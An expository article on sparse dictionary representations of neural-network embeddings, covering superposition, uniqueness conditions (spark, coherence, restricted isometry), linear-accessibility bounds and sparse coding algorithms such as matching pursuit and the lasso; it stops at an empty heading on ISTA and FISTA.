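# Bounded-sparsity representations and their use in interpreting embeddings

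## What it means for an embedding to have a bounded-sparsity representation

Neural networks turn words, sentences and images into lists of numbers called embeddings. An embedding with d numbers is a vector, a point in d-dimensional space. It has a bounded-sparsity representation when it equals a weighted sum of at most k directions from some fixed collection, where k is small. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, want such representations because a few meaningful directions are far easier to read than thousands of numbers. The two text-embedding models that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* produce vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers.

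Word vectors are the simplest embeddings. Each word has one vector, which is the same in every sentence. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, produces many more vectors. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then computes two more vectors per token. An attention block computes one using information from other tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each token separately, computes the other. The layer adds both to a running total called the residual stream. The term "embedding" covers all of these vectors, including those in hidden layers.

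### Why single coordinates are hard to read

For most embeddings, there is no reason to expect each number to have a meaning of its own, such as the 17th being high for animals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument why. If we multiply all the word vectors in a model by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse of M to the weights that come next, the two changes cancel. The model computes exactly what it computed before, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture of the old ones. The model's behaviour therefore gives us no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other. The same argument applies to the residual stream.

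In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could find meaning in individual coordinates of word vectors. They picked a coordinate, took four of the words that score highest on it, and added an intruder from the bottom half of its ranking. If the coordinate means something, a judge should spot the intruder. On ordinary word vectors, three judges were right 57% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers recoded the same vectors as sparse combinations of learned directions, accuracy rose to 71%. This suggests that ordinary coordinates carry some meaning and that sparse ones are easier to interpret, though not perfectly so.

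*Compressing Word Embeddings* (2015) lists the top-scoring words for the coordinates on which "motorbike" scores highest. In the original embedding, one of these lists includes the unrelated words "bancboston", "oshiomhole" and "30-sept". After sparse recoding, some lists contain related words, such as "vehicles, vehicle, cars" and "prix, races, race, laps", but "kool, electrons, pulpit" also appears.

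Another remedy is to rotate the axes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a method that rotates a set of word vectors until only a few values in each row or column are large. But rotating d axes still gives only d axes, and there may well be more than d properties worth naming.

MLP neurons are a partial exception to this. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, so an arbitrary change of coordinates there would change what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have long treated neurons as the wrong unit of analysis.

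Recent results are more favorable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that account for subject-verb agreement. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output. With a better scoring method, around 200 neurons accounted for the behavior almost perfectly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found in Gemma 3 4B that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as those of learned features, but that the same neuron mixes meanings over its full range of activity. These results don't show that the coordinates of word vectors or of the residual stream are interpretable.

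### Bases, dictionaries and codes

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d linearly independent directions, and every vector in the space has exactly one set of coordinates in that basis. A dictionary is a set of m directions, usually with m greater than d. Papers often call a dictionary with m greater than d an "overcomplete basis", though it is not a basis. The directions are called atoms and are normally scaled to length 1. They form the columns of a d × m matrix A.

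A code for an embedding v is a list z of m coefficients such that v = Az, or v = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ written out. The support of z is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. The L0 of z is the number of atoms in its support, and a code is k-sparse when its L0 is at most k.

Three atoms in the plane are enough to see what a dictionary buys and what it costs:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.8, 0.6).

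The atoms a₁ and a₂ form a basis, so the vector (1.6, 1.2) has only one code over them, which uses both atoms, with coefficients 1.6 and 1.2. The vector is also exactly twice a₃, so over the full dictionary it has the code (0, 0, 2), which uses one atom.

The cost is uniqueness. Because a₃ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂, any amount t of a₃ can stand in for a matching amount of a₁ and a₂, and

(1.6 − 0.8t, 1.2 − 0.6t, t)

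is a valid code for every number t. Setting t = 0 gives back the basis code, t = 2 gives the one-atom code, and every other value uses all three atoms. Of these infinitely many codes exactly one is 1-sparse, so in this case the bound k = 1 settles the matter. It doesn't always. The vector (1.8, 0.6) has no one-atom code and three two-atom codes: (1.8, 0.6, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −0.75, 2.25). Sparsity alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. Whether a bound forces a unique code depends on the dictionary and on k.

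The set of all k-sparse codes of length m is a union of "m choose k" subspaces, as *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) describes it. For any choice of k positions, the codes that are zero everywhere else form a k-dimensional subspace, because adding two of them or rescaling one never creates a non-zero entry outside those positions. Every k-sparse code lies in at least one such subspace, and there are "m choose k" ways to choose the positions. The limit has to be at most k non-zeros, not exactly k, because every subspace contains the zero code.

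Multiplying by A maps this union of subspaces to a union of subspaces in the embedding space, a generalisation that *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (2009) covers. With the three atoms above and k = 1, the possible embeddings lie on three lines through the origin, and the sum a₁ + a₂ = (1, 1) lies on none of them. More generally, *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) points out that a union of subspaces is usually not closed under addition.

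The hard part of finding a sparse code is choosing the support, because there can be a great many possible supports. Once the support is known, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients. One of the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained has 4,096 atoms and allows 32 per input, which makes about 10⁸⁰ possible supports, each with its own subspace.

### Versions of the bound

Papers use the word "sparse" for promises of quite different strength.

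A bounded-sparsity representation can be exact or approximate. The vector (1.6, 1.3) is not a multiple of any of the three atoms, so it has no exact 1-sparse code. But 2.06a₃ is only 0.08 away from it, so it is 1-sparse within an error of ε = 0.08. Baraniuk and colleagues call a vector compressible when its coefficients, sorted by size, shrink at least as fast as a power of their rank. Keeping only the k largest coefficients then leaves an error that shrinks as a power of k. Such a vector has no true k, because keeping more coefficients just reduces the error further. Calling embeddings k-sparse without giving ε therefore conveys very little, since any embedding is k-sparse within a large enough ε.

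If the atoms span the space, any vector has an exact code with at most d non-zeros, so a bound is informative only when k is well below d. A high percentage of zeros doesn't guarantee this. Faruqui and colleagues turned one set of 48-number word vectors into codes of length 960 that were 93% zeros, which leaves about 67 non-zero coefficients per code, more than the 48 numbers in the original vector.

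A strict bound allows at most k non-zeros for every input. Work with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to produce sparse codes, usually reports the average number of non-zeros per input (L0) instead. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the published autoencoder with L0 closest to 100 for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 100 over ten inputs, nine could have 50 non-zeros each and one could have 550.

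A penalty gives a weaker guarantee still. Faruqui and colleagues minimised the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), which pushes many coefficients to zero but doesn't guarantee a particular number of non-zero coefficients for any word. Theoretical work often models sparsity with a probability instead. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues let each feature be non-zero with a small probability p. If there are m features, an input has pm non-zero features on average and occasionally many more.

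It also matters whether coefficients can be negative. If they can't, a property and its opposite need separate atoms, and some codes are ruled out, including one of the three for the vector (1.8, 0.6). A guarantee for non-negative codes can fail completely for signed ones. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three atoms in the plane at 120° to one another. If one atom is active with coefficient t > 0, the dot products of the embedding with the three atoms are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers the code exactly, so two dimensions are enough for three features. If the coefficient is −t instead, the dot products are −t, t/2 and t/2, and the same procedure drops the active atom and keeps the two that were off.

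### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

So far this is only geometry. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about trained models: that their embeddings actually have this form. In symbols,

f(x) = Az(x), with z(x) k-sparse.

Here x is an input and f(x) is its embedding at some layer. Each column of A is the direction for one feature, a property of the input such as "mentions tennis". The matrix A does not depend on x, so the tennis direction is the same in a match report and in a poem. The coefficient zᵢ(x) gives the strength of feature i. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", Peng and colleagues would expect non-zero coefficients for tennis, for each player, for an event in England and for a decisive victory, and zeros for nearly everything else. Using the product Az(x) assumes that features combine by addition. "Linear" refers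 only to this addition, and Elhage and colleagues expect the features themselves to be nonlinear functions of the input.

Without the sparsity condition, the equation holds for any model, because one can set A to the identity matrix and z(x) to f(x). Any model also meets the definition if the dictionary can be arbitrarily large, because one atom per possible input makes every embedding 1-sparse. Formal definitions therefore put conditions on A. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, require m to be much larger than d, k to be much smaller than m, and the atoms to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two have an absolute cosine similarity above a small ε. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) keeps these conditions but replaces the equals sign with ≈. Peng and colleagues instead require that A never shrink a 2k-sparse coefficient vector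 below a fixed fraction of its length. Since the difference between two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, this ensures that different codes give different embeddings.

The hypothesis is often paired with the claim that a single dot product can read off each feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls this linear accessibility and shows that it is a stronger requirement. In the three-atom dictionary, the embedding 2a₃ contains no a₁, yet its dot product with a₁ is 1.6 because the two directions overlap. This effect is called interference. If any decoding method is allowed, a dimension d of order k log(m/k) is enough to store m features. Reading them all linearly takes a dimension of at least order (k²/log k) · log(m/k), even if the direction used to read a feature can differ from its atom.

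The definitions combine the choices differently:

| Source | Match to the embedding | Limit on the code | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | exact | at most k | any sign |
| *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* | approximate | at most k | any sign |
| Peng and colleagues | exact | at most k for every input | zero or positive |
| Garg and colleagues | exact | at most k | between −1 and 1 |
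| Shi and colleagues | approximate | none in the definition itself | any sign |

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal and the features can interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues offer two reasons why this interference might be tolerable. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension d, and features that are rarely active rarely interfere.

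"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse. Its example is a small network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

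That is a toy model, and applying it to language models is an inference. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that it applies. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neurons and their directions are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features while the directions stay perpendicular. The size of a trained dictionary does not prove it either. The largest that Peng and colleagues built has 131,072 atoms, but they chose that number, and the number of features in the model is unknown.

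### Where the idea came from

Bruno Olshausen and David Field brought sparse coding into neuroscience in 1996, when they learned a sparse code for natural images whose atoms resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. A year later they asked whether the visual cortex itself uses an overcomplete code.

Engineers use sparse representations to save space. Image formats such as JPEG, for example, compute an image's coefficients over a fixed basis and discard the small ones. Many of the guarantees that interpretability researchers now use come from mid-2000s work on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements.

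Linear structure in word vectors first drew attention through analogies. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) connects this to the newer view of embeddings as sparse sums of attributes. If "king" is royal plus male, "queen" royal plus female, "man" person plus male and "woman" person plus female, then both differences equal male minus female.

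*SPINE* (2017) traces the development of sparse word vectors from non-negative sparse embeddings in 2012 to a method by Faruqui and colleagues that could recode any existing set of word vectors. Their sparse versions outperformed the originals on standard language tasks by an average of 4.2 points. *Word Equations* (2020) cites a 2019 method that recoded word2vec embeddings into "word factors".

The paper *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* treated a transformer's contextual embeddings as sums of "transformer factors". Elhage and colleagues made the argument from superposition in 2022. From 2023, sparse autoencoders became the usual way to learn the dictionary.

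## When a bound on sparsity makes the decomposition unique

With the atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.8, 0.6), the vector (1.6, 1.2) has exactly one code that uses a single atom, but (1.8, 0.6) has three codes that use two. Reading meaning from a code requires the code to be unique. If an embedding equals "tennis" plus "London" and also equals "chess" plus "Paris", the embedding gives no reason to prefer either reading. So the first thing to check is whether a dictionary allows two different k-sparse codes for the same embedding. This check assumes the dictionary is known and does not address whether the data determine it.

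### Spark

A set of atoms is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals the zero vector. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set. In the three-atom dictionary, any two atoms are independent, but 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − a₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

Every embedding has at most one k-sparse code if and only if the spark is greater than 2k. *Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) states this as a theorem. To see why a spark greater than 2k is sufficient, suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes for the same embedding. Then Az = Az′, so the difference h = z − z′ satisfies Ah = 0. Each code has at most k non-zero entries, so h has at most 2k, and Ah is a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms. A spark greater than 2k means that every 2k atoms are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero only if all the weights are zero, which gives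 z = z′.

For the converse, suppose that some set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. Then there is a non-zero h with at most 2k non-zero entries and Ah = 0. We can split those entries into two groups of at most k, then put one group in z and the other, with the signs reversed, in z′. Then z − z′ = h, so z and z′ are different k-sparse codes for the same embedding. In the three-atom dictionary, this step rewrites 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − a₃ = 0 as 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = a₃.

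Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d + 1, and k-sparse codes cannot all be unique once k exceeds d/2. A dictionary of random directions reaches this limit because any d of them are linearly independent with probability 1. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, every k-sparse code in such a dictionary is therefore unique up to k = 2,048, however many atoms the dictionary has.

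The condition is weaker if coefficients cannot be negative. Two different non-negative k-sparse codes can give the same vector only if some non-zero h with Ah = 0 has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. In the earlier example of three atoms in the plane at 120° to one another, the atoms sum to zero, and every h with Ah = 0 is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Non-negative codes with up to two active atoms are therefore unique, although the spark is only 3. Uniqueness fails if all three atoms can be active, even though their directions are spread as widely as possible. As Shi and colleagues point out, activating all three equally gives the same vector as activating none, so no decoder can recover which code produced it.

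### Coherence

No known method can compute the spark of a large trained dictionary in practice. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general algorithm for it is known. With 131,072 atoms, checking uniqueness at k = 32 by brute force would mean testing about 10²³⁸ sets of 64 atoms.

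Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It is much easier to compute because it involves only pairs, of which 131,072 atoms have about 8.6 billion. It also gives a lower bound on the spark. Take a smallest dependent set, with s atoms, and pick the atom with the largest weight in absolute value. Dividing by that weight expresses this atom as a sum of the other s − 1 atoms with weights between −1 and 1. The atom's dot product with itself is 1, while its dot product with the sum is at most (s − 1)μ. So 1 ≤ (s − 1)μ, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. (*Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) gets the same bound from a theorem about eigenvalues.) The spark therefore exceeds 2k whenever

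k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

When m is greater than d, coherence cannot be zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest value it could take:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

The bound follows from the m × m matrix of dot products between all pairs of atoms. This matrix has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which sum to m because the diagonal consists of m ones. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore sum to at least m²/d, and so do the squares of the matrix's entries. The diagonal contributes m to that total, leaving at least m²/d − m for the other m(m − 1) entries. The largest squared entry among these is at least their average, which gives the bound.

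For d = 4,096 and m = 131,072, the size of the largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained, the Welch bound is 0.0154. Even a dictionary that attained this bound would guarantee uniqueness only for up to 33 active atoms (k < 33.01).

Random directions give a weaker guarantee. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, but coherence is the largest value among 8.6 billion pairs. That is about 6.4 times the typical size, or 0.10, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 5. The guarantee can be weaker still for a trained dictionary, since a single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9 reduces it to k = 1, even if all the other pairs are orthogonal.

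The same random dictionary has unique codes up to k = 2,048, as its spark shows. The coherence condition fails to cover most of this range because its proof treats every dot product as if it were as large as the largest one in the dictionary, and as if they all added up with the same sign. *Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* calls the resulting bound "too strict in general". A better-designed dictionary cannot improve the guarantee much, since the Welch bound is close to 1/√d for large m, which limits the guaranteed k to about √d/2.

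The spark condition is a worst-case condition, because a single embedding with two codes violates it. Most embeddings can have unique codes even when a few do not. It is enough that every k + 1 atoms are independent. Two different sets of k atoms then span different k-dimensional subspaces, which overlap in a subspace of lower dimension, as two planes in ordinary space meet in a line. If the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, the probability that an embedding lies in one of these overlaps is zero. If the atoms have random directions, almost every k-sparse embedding therefore has a unique k-sparse code for any k below d.

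### Restricted isometry

These results assume exact equality, but embeddings match their sparse codes only approximately. Two very different codes might produce almost the same embedding, and in practice that is as bad as a tie. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules out such near-ties. A dictionary has the property at order s, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

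for every s-sparse z, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes.

For unique k-sparse codes, the relevant order is 2k, as with spark. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an embedding to within ε, their reconstructions are within 2ε of each other, so by the left-hand inequality the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Random dictionaries satisfy RIP with high probability when d is at least of order k·log(m/k). This lets k grow almost in proportion to d, whereas the coherence bound limits k to order √d. But RIP is hard to check. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that finding the smallest δ is NP-hard in general. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows that for δ extremely close to 1, RIP holds exactly when the spark is large enough, so a fast test for RIP would also be a fast test for spark. Of the three,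 only coherence is easy to compute for a large trained dictionary, but it gives the weakest guarantee.

It is therefore unclear whether learned dictionaries have unique sparse codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the question "poorly understood". *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that a dictionary from a sparse autoencoder passed a check of coherence and sparsity. But the check used the condition k < c/μ for an unspecified constant c, so passing it does not show that the dictionary meets the explicit condition above.

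*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tests a different sufficient condition for uniqueness. In these autoencoders, each atom has only a few non-zero coordinates, in a fixed random pattern. The paper proves that k-sparse codes are unique if every set of 2k atoms covers enough different coordinates and no atom concentrates its weight on too few coordinates. None of the trained dictionaries met this condition. They had 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with k between 16 and 128. Coherence can't guarantee uniqueness for them either, because the Welch bound limits its guarantee to k = 12 at that size.

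Mendoza-Smith notes that the networks still reconstructed embeddings successfully, and concludes that the certificates are loose. That may well be right, since codes can be unique even when a sufficient condition for uniqueness isn't met. But successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the codes are unique, because competing codes would all reconstruct the embedding.

How much two codes for the same embedding can differ also depends on the size of the reconstruction error. An ordinary sparse autoencoder in the same experiments, with k = 64, had an average error of 34% of the embedding's length. Even if its dictionary had RIP at order 128 with δ = 0.4, two codes with that error could still differ by as much as 2 × 0.34/√0.6, or 88% of the embedding's length.

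### How many features fit

Even when the decomposition is unique, a model or a researcher still has to find it. The number of dimensions this takes depends on whether the features must be linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues call features linearly accessible if each feature i has a fixed probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the embedding is within ε of zᵢ, for every k-sparse z with coefficients between −1 and 1.

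Without that requirement, d of order k·log(m/k) is enough. The proof comes from compressed sensing. With a suitable dictionary and d of that order, the right code is always the one with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the embedding. This code is not a linear function of the embedding. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), recovering it this way fails sharply when d falls below about k·log(m/k).

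The spark condition alone would require only d ≥ 2k. The extra logarithmic factor is needed for stability. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of storing the k largest coefficients and their positions in the list. This takes a number of dimensions proportional to k, but a slight error in a stored position would switch on the wrong feature.

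Linear probes need more dimensions than compressed sensing does, with d at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Garg and colleagues also prove that d of order k²·log m is enough. These two bounds nearly match, and both grow roughly as k², whereas the bound for compressed sensing grows in proportion to k. Still, for a fixed k, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with d.

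Both proofs rest on interference. The reading for feature i is

⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ = z₁⟨bᵢ, a₁⟩ + z₂⟨bᵢ, a₂⟩ + … + zₘ⟨bᵢ, aₘ⟩.

Ideally ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is 1 and all the other dot products, which cause the interference, are 0.

We can show that k²·log m dimensions are enough by using each atom as its own probe and choosing atoms with coherence below ε/k. At most k features are active, so the total interference is below k · ε/k = ε. Random atoms with coordinates ±1/√d have coherence this low once d is large enough. A given pair has a dot product above μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), and summing over all pairs shows that d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/p)) suffices, where p is the allowed probability of failure. Setting μ = ε/k gives the factor of k².

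The lower bound is harder. One might try to prove that too many atoms in too few dimensions must overlap, but overlapping atoms are not necessarily a problem when probes can differ from atoms. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the atoms point in nearly the same direction, all the probes do too, and each probe is almost orthogonal to its own atom, yet the probes read every feature accurately. (The trick is to add one long vector to all the atoms and another to all the probes.)

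The proof uses BᵀA, the matrix of dot products between probes and atoms. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, any group of m/(4k + 1) features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

Consider a graph with one point per feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every group of that size contains a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has enough lines that some probe must have interference above ε/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign. If exactly k features of the same sign are active, the probe's output is off by more than ε for a feature that is absent, which contradicts the requirement.

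Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the probes does not change the order of the lower bound. The encoder of a standard ReLU sparse autoencoder has probes of this form. Garg and colleagues prove the result for features that are either on or off, when the only task is to tell which are on.

### A million features, 100 active

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a million features, of which 100 are active. Non-linear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A transformer with 4,096 dimensions would have plenty for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

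These figures come from setting the unknown constants to 1. The first is 100 × ln(10,000) = 921, and the second is (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 20,000. The theorems don't specify the constants or the base of the logarithm, and using base 2 would raise the first figure to about 1,330.

The second figure has a further problem because the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only when ε is greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 in this example. Coefficients lie between −1 and 1, so guessing zero for every feature already keeps the error to 1 or less. The theorem is meant for k of order log m, and the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. The example illustrates how differently the two formulas grow, but it doesn't establish that linear recovery is impossible in 4,096 dimensions.

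The upper bound has large explicit constants. For an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the random construction above would use about 2.6 million dimensions for these million features, while giving each feature its own orthogonal direction would take only one million.

### Typical inputs

Linear probes work much better if they only have to handle typical inputs. Take 131,072 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, with 32 chosen at random to be active at strength 1, and read each feature with its own atom. An active feature should read about 1 and an inactive one about 0. The interference terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √(32/4,096), or 0.09, and the largest error among all 131,072 readings is only about 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 then separates active features from inactive ones.

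If the 32 active atoms are chosen to be those most closely aligned with one inactive feature, their contributions to its readout all have the same sign and add up to about 1.9, nearly twice the correct readout for an active feature. A random draw would almost never produce this set, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it. Interference grows as √k for random sets and as k for aligned ones, so the required dimension grows as k for random sets and as k² for a worst-case guarantee.

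Vompa turns the typical case into a theorem. For random directions, any set of k active features chosen independently of those directions, and no noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/p).

With a million features, 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.6 million for the worst-case construction. By the same formula, 4,096 dimensions are enough for only about 26 active features. The formula is conservative, though. In Vompa's simulations, a less conservative estimate based on the normal distribution came close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

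*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives exact constants for a more demanding task, in which one layer must report for every pair of features whether both are active. When directions and inputs are random and log k is small compared with log m, getting every answer right with high probability takes 8k·ln m dimensions with a threshold halfway between the two cases, and 2k·ln m with the best weights and thresholds. Driving the expected number of errors to zero takes twice as many dimensions, because errors come in clusters. One unusually bad reading of a feature affects every pair that includes it, so a rare input can add many errors to the average.

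The weak point of typical-case results is their assumption that which features are active is independent of how their directions are arranged, which may well be false in trained models. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and that the interference between them then makes them easier to read. The same overlap could mislead a probe on a text about Christmas in July. Vompa also describes the link between these theorems and real language models as speculative, because nobody has shown that the models' feature directions are distributed as the theorems require.

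## Finding the active components when the dictionary is given

There are two ways to state the problem of finding a sparse code for an embedding v over a known dictionary A. The first fixes the number of atoms and asks for the smallest error:

minimise ‖v − Az‖ subject to L0(z) ≤ k.

The second fixes the error and asks for the fewest atoms:

minimise L0(z) subject to ‖v − Az‖ ≤ ε.

The first form suits someone who can only read, say, 20 components. The second suits someone who needs an accurate reconstruction.

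Both forms are NP-hard. One proof starts from another NP-hard problem, which is to decide, given 3q objects and a list of triples of them, whether some q of the triples cover every object exactly once. Each triple becomes an atom with equal nonzero entries at its three objects and zeros elsewhere, and v has a 1 for every object. An exact code for v needs an active atom at each of the 3q positions, and q atoms can reach that many positions only if no two of them overlap. So v has an exact code with q atoms if and only if the triples problem has a solution, and a fast method for sparse coding would also solve that problem. This result concerns the worst dictionaries, and fast methods find the right code on many others.

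The three atoms from the first section make an example small enough to solve by hand. Let a₁ = (1, 0) stand for "tennis", a₂ = (0, 1) for "London" and a₃ = (0.8, 0.6) for "Wimbledon", which overlaps with both. Like (1.8, 0.6) earlier, the embedding v = (1, 1) has three exact two-atom codes and no one-atom code:

- tennis and London: (1, 1, 0)
- London and Wimbledon: (0, 0.25, 1.25)
- tennis and Wimbledon: (−1/3, 0, 5/3)

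Both forms of the problem accept all three, so the answer depends on the method.

### Greedy selection

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced matching pursuit in 1993. It builds a code one atom at a time and tracks the residual r, the part of the embedding v that the code does not yet reconstruct. At the start, r = v. Each step computes the dot product of r with every atom and picks the atom whose dot product is largest in absolute value. It then adds that dot product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the same multiple of the atom from r.

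For (1, 1), the dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so "Wimbledon" comes first, with a coefficient of 1.4. The residual is now (−0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. Its dot products with the atoms are −0.12, 0.16 and 0, so "London" comes next, with a coefficient of 0.16. A third step gives "tennis" a coefficient of −0.12, and the residual is zero. The final code, (−0.12, 0.16, 1.4), uses three atoms, although two would be enough.

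The extra atom appears because matching pursuit never revises its earlier coefficients. Once "London" enters, 1.4 is no longer the best coefficient for "Wimbledon", since the two atoms overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit, also from 1993, selects atoms in the same way but refits all the coefficients by least squares after each selection. In the example, it also picks "Wimbledon" and then "London", but the refit changes their coefficients to 1.25 and 0.25. The sum 1.25a₃ + 0.25a₂ equals v exactly, so the method stops. The refit also makes the residual orthogonal to every atom chosen so far, so the method never picks the same atom twice.

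In both methods, most of the computation is dot products. With 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, one step takes about 540 million multiplications, and 32 steps take about 17 billion. The least-squares refit adds little when k is small.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* explains that each step of matching pursuit refines the reconstruction, which converges to the closest point to v that the dictionary can express. A user can therefore choose the number of steps for each input. But convergence does not guarantee that the selected atoms are the right ones.

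Orthogonal matching pursuit does have a guarantee about the atoms, and the proof is short. Suppose v is a sum of k atoms and the largest coefficient has absolute value c. The dot product of v with that atom would be c in absolute value if the atoms were orthogonal. The other k − 1 atoms can reduce it by at most (k − 1)μc, where μ is the coherence. The dot product with an inactive atom is at most kμc. So the first pick is certain to be an active atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to

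k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The new residual is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies at every step, and after k steps the method has found them all. The condition this requires is the same one that guarantees uniqueness. The three-atom dictionary has a coherence of 0.8, which makes the limit on k 1.125, so the guarantee covers one active atom but not two. If the model really built (1, 1) as "tennis" plus "London", greedy selection would choose the wrong atom at the first step.

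### The L1 relaxation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the classical methods into greedy ones and convex ones. The convex methods replace the number of non-zero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm. This turns a search over supports into a problem with no false minima. Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce v exactly, and any linear programming solver can compute it. The lasso allows some error and minimises

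½‖v − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where a larger λ gives a sparser code.

In the example, the L1 norm is 2 for the code that uses "tennis" and "London", 1.5 for "London" and "Wimbledon", and 2 for "tennis" and "Wimbledon". Every exact code has the form (1 − 0.8t, 1 − 0.6t, t), and its L1 norm is smallest at t = 1.25. So basis pursuit returns 1.25a₃ + 0.25a₂, the same code as orthogonal matching pursuit. Both methods select "Wimbledon" because it points almost in the direction of v, so a code that uses it can represent v with less total weight.

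The lasso gives a slightly different answer. At its minimum, every active atom has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual (or −λ, if its coefficient is negative), and no atom has a larger one in absolute value. For (1, 1), the code is therefore zero when λ is at least 1.4, contains only "Wimbledon" when λ is between 0.4 and 1.4, and also contains "London" when λ is below 0.4. At λ = 0.2, the code is (0, 0.125, 1.125).

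The penalty has shrunk both coefficients, the smaller one by half. The error is 0.22, which is more than the 0.2 from using "Wimbledon" alone with its best coefficient. The usual remedy is to keep the atoms that the lasso selects and refit their coefficients by least squares.

Basis pursuit recovers the right code under the same coherence condition as orthogonal matching pursuit. The compressed-sensing results in the previous section also apply to basis pursuit, and they allow a much larger k.

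### ISTA and FISTA

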